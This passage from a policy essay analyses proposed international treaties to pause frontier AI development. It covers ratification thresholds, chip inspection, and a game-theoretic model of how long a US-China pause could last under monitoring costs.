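The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a far more restrictive text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a leading model of that period. Members would also have to put every sizeable cluster of AI chips under inspection within 120 days.

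None of the draft's fifteen articles is devoted to entry into force or accession, and no clause lists required members, but the agreement could not operate without the United States and China. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Inspectors from both countries must also approve any training run of more than 10²² operations, whichever member conducts it.

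Other states could join, and the council might admit some of them as council members. Ordinary members would have no vote, and the council could amend the agreement without their consent. The main reward for joining would be access to hardware. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would be denied by default. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with outsiders, but a country without AI chips would also be unable to train a frontier model by current methods. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside a member state.

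If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or bomb an outsider's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence, but it is contested whether that right applies when no attack has taken place. The threat may deter a weak state, but a nuclear-armed one could reasonably doubt that anyone would carry it out.

A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. That would deter open departures more than an ordinary exit clause does, provided that the departing state complied. The draft's commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The commentary suggests stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that let the United States and China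 shut down each other's chips.

The consensus rule also weakens inspection. A surprise visit to a suspected site needs the whole council's approval, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers.

Plan A, which Larsen and colleagues published in 2026 for the AI Futures Project, starts with the same two countries. As Gan summarises it, both would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The institute's draft would stop development at once, perhaps for decades. Plan A requires less at first and sets a restart date, but by 2035 both countries would have systems that could help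 them break the pause quickly.

### A condition about danger

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose what they call a conditional treaty. Models above a set amount of training computation would undergo audits, and an international network of government safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The condition is therefore the danger found in an audit, not the number of states that have joined.

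Such a treaty would still need a participation threshold. Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. If only the listed institutes took part, they could halt an American project while a Chinese rival carried on. The American developer would have a strong reason to dispute the audit, and grounds to do so, since Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

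The amount of computation that triggers oversight also affects who must join. Scholefield and colleagues found limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations in proposals for international agreements. By the figures in the institute's draft, about 120 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, and they would have cost less than $4 million in 2025. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same time. A low limit leaves a wider safety margin, but many more states could break it.

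### A count, a share or a list

Suppose six states have all the world's AI computing power, in these invented shares: A 55%, B 20%, C 10%, D 6%, E 5% and F 4%.

| The treaty takes effect when | States that can block it alone | Smallest share it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Any four have ratified | None | 25% |
| Members have 70% of computing power | A | 70% |
| Members have 85% of computing power | A and B | 85% |
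| A and B have ratified | A and B | 75% |
| A, B and any two others have ratified | A and B | 84% |

If the threshold only counts states, the four smallest can bring the treaty into force and leave three-quarters of the computing power unrestrained. A threshold of 70% requires A to join but not B, so A could be bound while its closest rival was free. A would probably refuse and insist on a higher threshold or on naming B as a required member.

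A threshold of 85% gives both A and B a veto and can make a smaller state pivotal too. After A and B have ratified, the treaty needs another 10 percentage points, which C can supply alone. If C refuses, the treaty can't take effect without D, because E and F have only 9% between them. D could then bargain over its ratification, as Russia did over Kyoto, even though D's share is much smaller than Russia's was.

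Computing power is also a less steady measure than emissions. Suppose B's computing power doubles every six months and everyone else's doubles every year. After one year, B's share rises from 20% to 33%, so B can block a 70% threshold based on current figures. The ozone and Kyoto treaties avoided this problem by using figures from a past year, but for AI such figures would soon misrepresent who matters.

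Somebody must also count the chips. The institute's draft suggests that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. Negotiators would have to decide whether chips that a company from A operates in C count towards A's share or C's. A state might overstate its total to gain a veto, or hide chips from inspectors.

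A list of named parties needs no such count, and it suits a danger that any one leading developer could cause. If restraint by A is worth little without restraint by B, A has no reason to waive B's signature, so the threshold is credible. But the list can go out of date. If D reaches the frontier after the treaty takes effect, a clause that names only A and B gives D no reason to join.

Taiwan complicates any list of states because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state. The institute's draft proposes that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it admits international inspectors.

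### How long two states could sustain a pause

Two ratifications may be enough to start a pause, but each state must still prefer keeping it to secretly breaking it. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on how much monitoring it takes to deter a secret programme and how much that monitoring costs.

In the main example, each state gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1.0 from a race, before it pays for monitoring. A state that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors find the programme in time, the other state resumes too, and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 2.5, the same as from the pause. More than two-thirds of secret programmes would still succeed at that level, so the pause depends on states deciding not to try.

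How much monitoring this takes depends on how long inspectors have. The follower starts six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. During the pause, however, both states keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. Inspectors then have less time, so the states must pay for more intensive monitoring:

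| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each state | Each state's payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race would give each state a payoff of 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Monitoring reaches that cost after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race than pay for them.

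The length of the pause depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot start. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the pause lasts 10.9 months. It also lasts 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after a discovery. An agreement that both states do equal safety research, verified by inspectors, would extend the pause to 25.5 months by making cooperation safer and so more valuable. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the outset, and no pause between them would hold at the original monitoring cost.

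The payoffs are illustrative and assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. In the AI Futures Project scenario behind much of the model, the chance is 80%. At that level the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a secret programme by racing, so its threat to race is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is only 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the states gain so little from pausing that they would abandon the pause almost immediately. In this model, a pause lasts only if the danger is great enough to justify inspections but small enough that a state would risk a race in response to cheating.

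Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader brings a lasting advantage. In the main example, a leader that paused for the full 36 months planned would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If finishing first were all that mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat, and the pause would not end just because the follower needed less and less time to catch up.

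Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the one in Gan's example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or larger gains from cooperation. The institute's draft could slow that growth by letting its council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

### Two powers first, or many?

A treaty is easier to bring into force when only two states must ratify it. If each required state had an independent 80% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is 64% with two states and only 11% with ten. Two states could also change the rules quickly as the technology changed, which is why the institute's draft keeps its council small. Gan adds that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake.

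Small coalitions are also less of a problem when the parties are this unequal. In the linear model, only two parties sign when the benefits are large, which achieves little if there are ten equal parties. In the invented example above, A and B together have 75% of the computing power, so an agreement between those two would cover most of it.

The strongest reason to want more members is that developers outside the treaty would catch up. The institute's draft estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. That period is not much longer than the pause in Gan's main example, which leaves out third countries.

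The two powers would also need outside help to restrain each other. A limit on chip production would require the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, which is home to ASML, the world's only maker of a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands have few frontier developers, so a threshold based on computing power could be met without them.

These governments need not all ratify before the treaty takes effect, but adding them later is difficult because C is no longer pivotal once A and B are bound. The institute's draft would rely on chip controls and sanctions to bring C in. Negotiators could instead let the limits lapse after two years unless C and D had joined, so that a refusal would restart the race. A and B would have reason to let the limits lapse if C was about to build dangerous AI, because their restraint would then protect nobody. If C was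 still far behind, they would gain by extending the pause without it, so C could safely ignore the threat.

The most serious objection is that neither leading power would sign. The institute concedes in its draft that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to halt AI development, and that the United States would give up a technological lead. The United States has not ratified even the Council of Europe's undemanding convention. If a treaty requires both countries and one refuses, nobody is bound. The test ban has not taken effect in thirty years because countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

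A list of countries that must join before the treaty takes effect can reassure a government that would accept a joint pause but fears going first. But if a government would rather race than join a verified pause, changing the threshold won't help. In its draft, the institute expects leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. They may, but this is untested. A government could accept that the danger is real and still think its own developers are the safest people to face it.

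A large lead does not make agreement easier either. If the leader expected to get 60% of the control after a race, instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and Gan's pause would last only 2.9 months. But a large lead also gives inspectors time to catch the follower if it cheats.

Either government could usefully pay for research into cheaper ways to monitor chips without any ratifications, whatever its rival did. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring would sustain the pause until month 31.8, when too little of the planned three years would remain for a secret programme to catch up.
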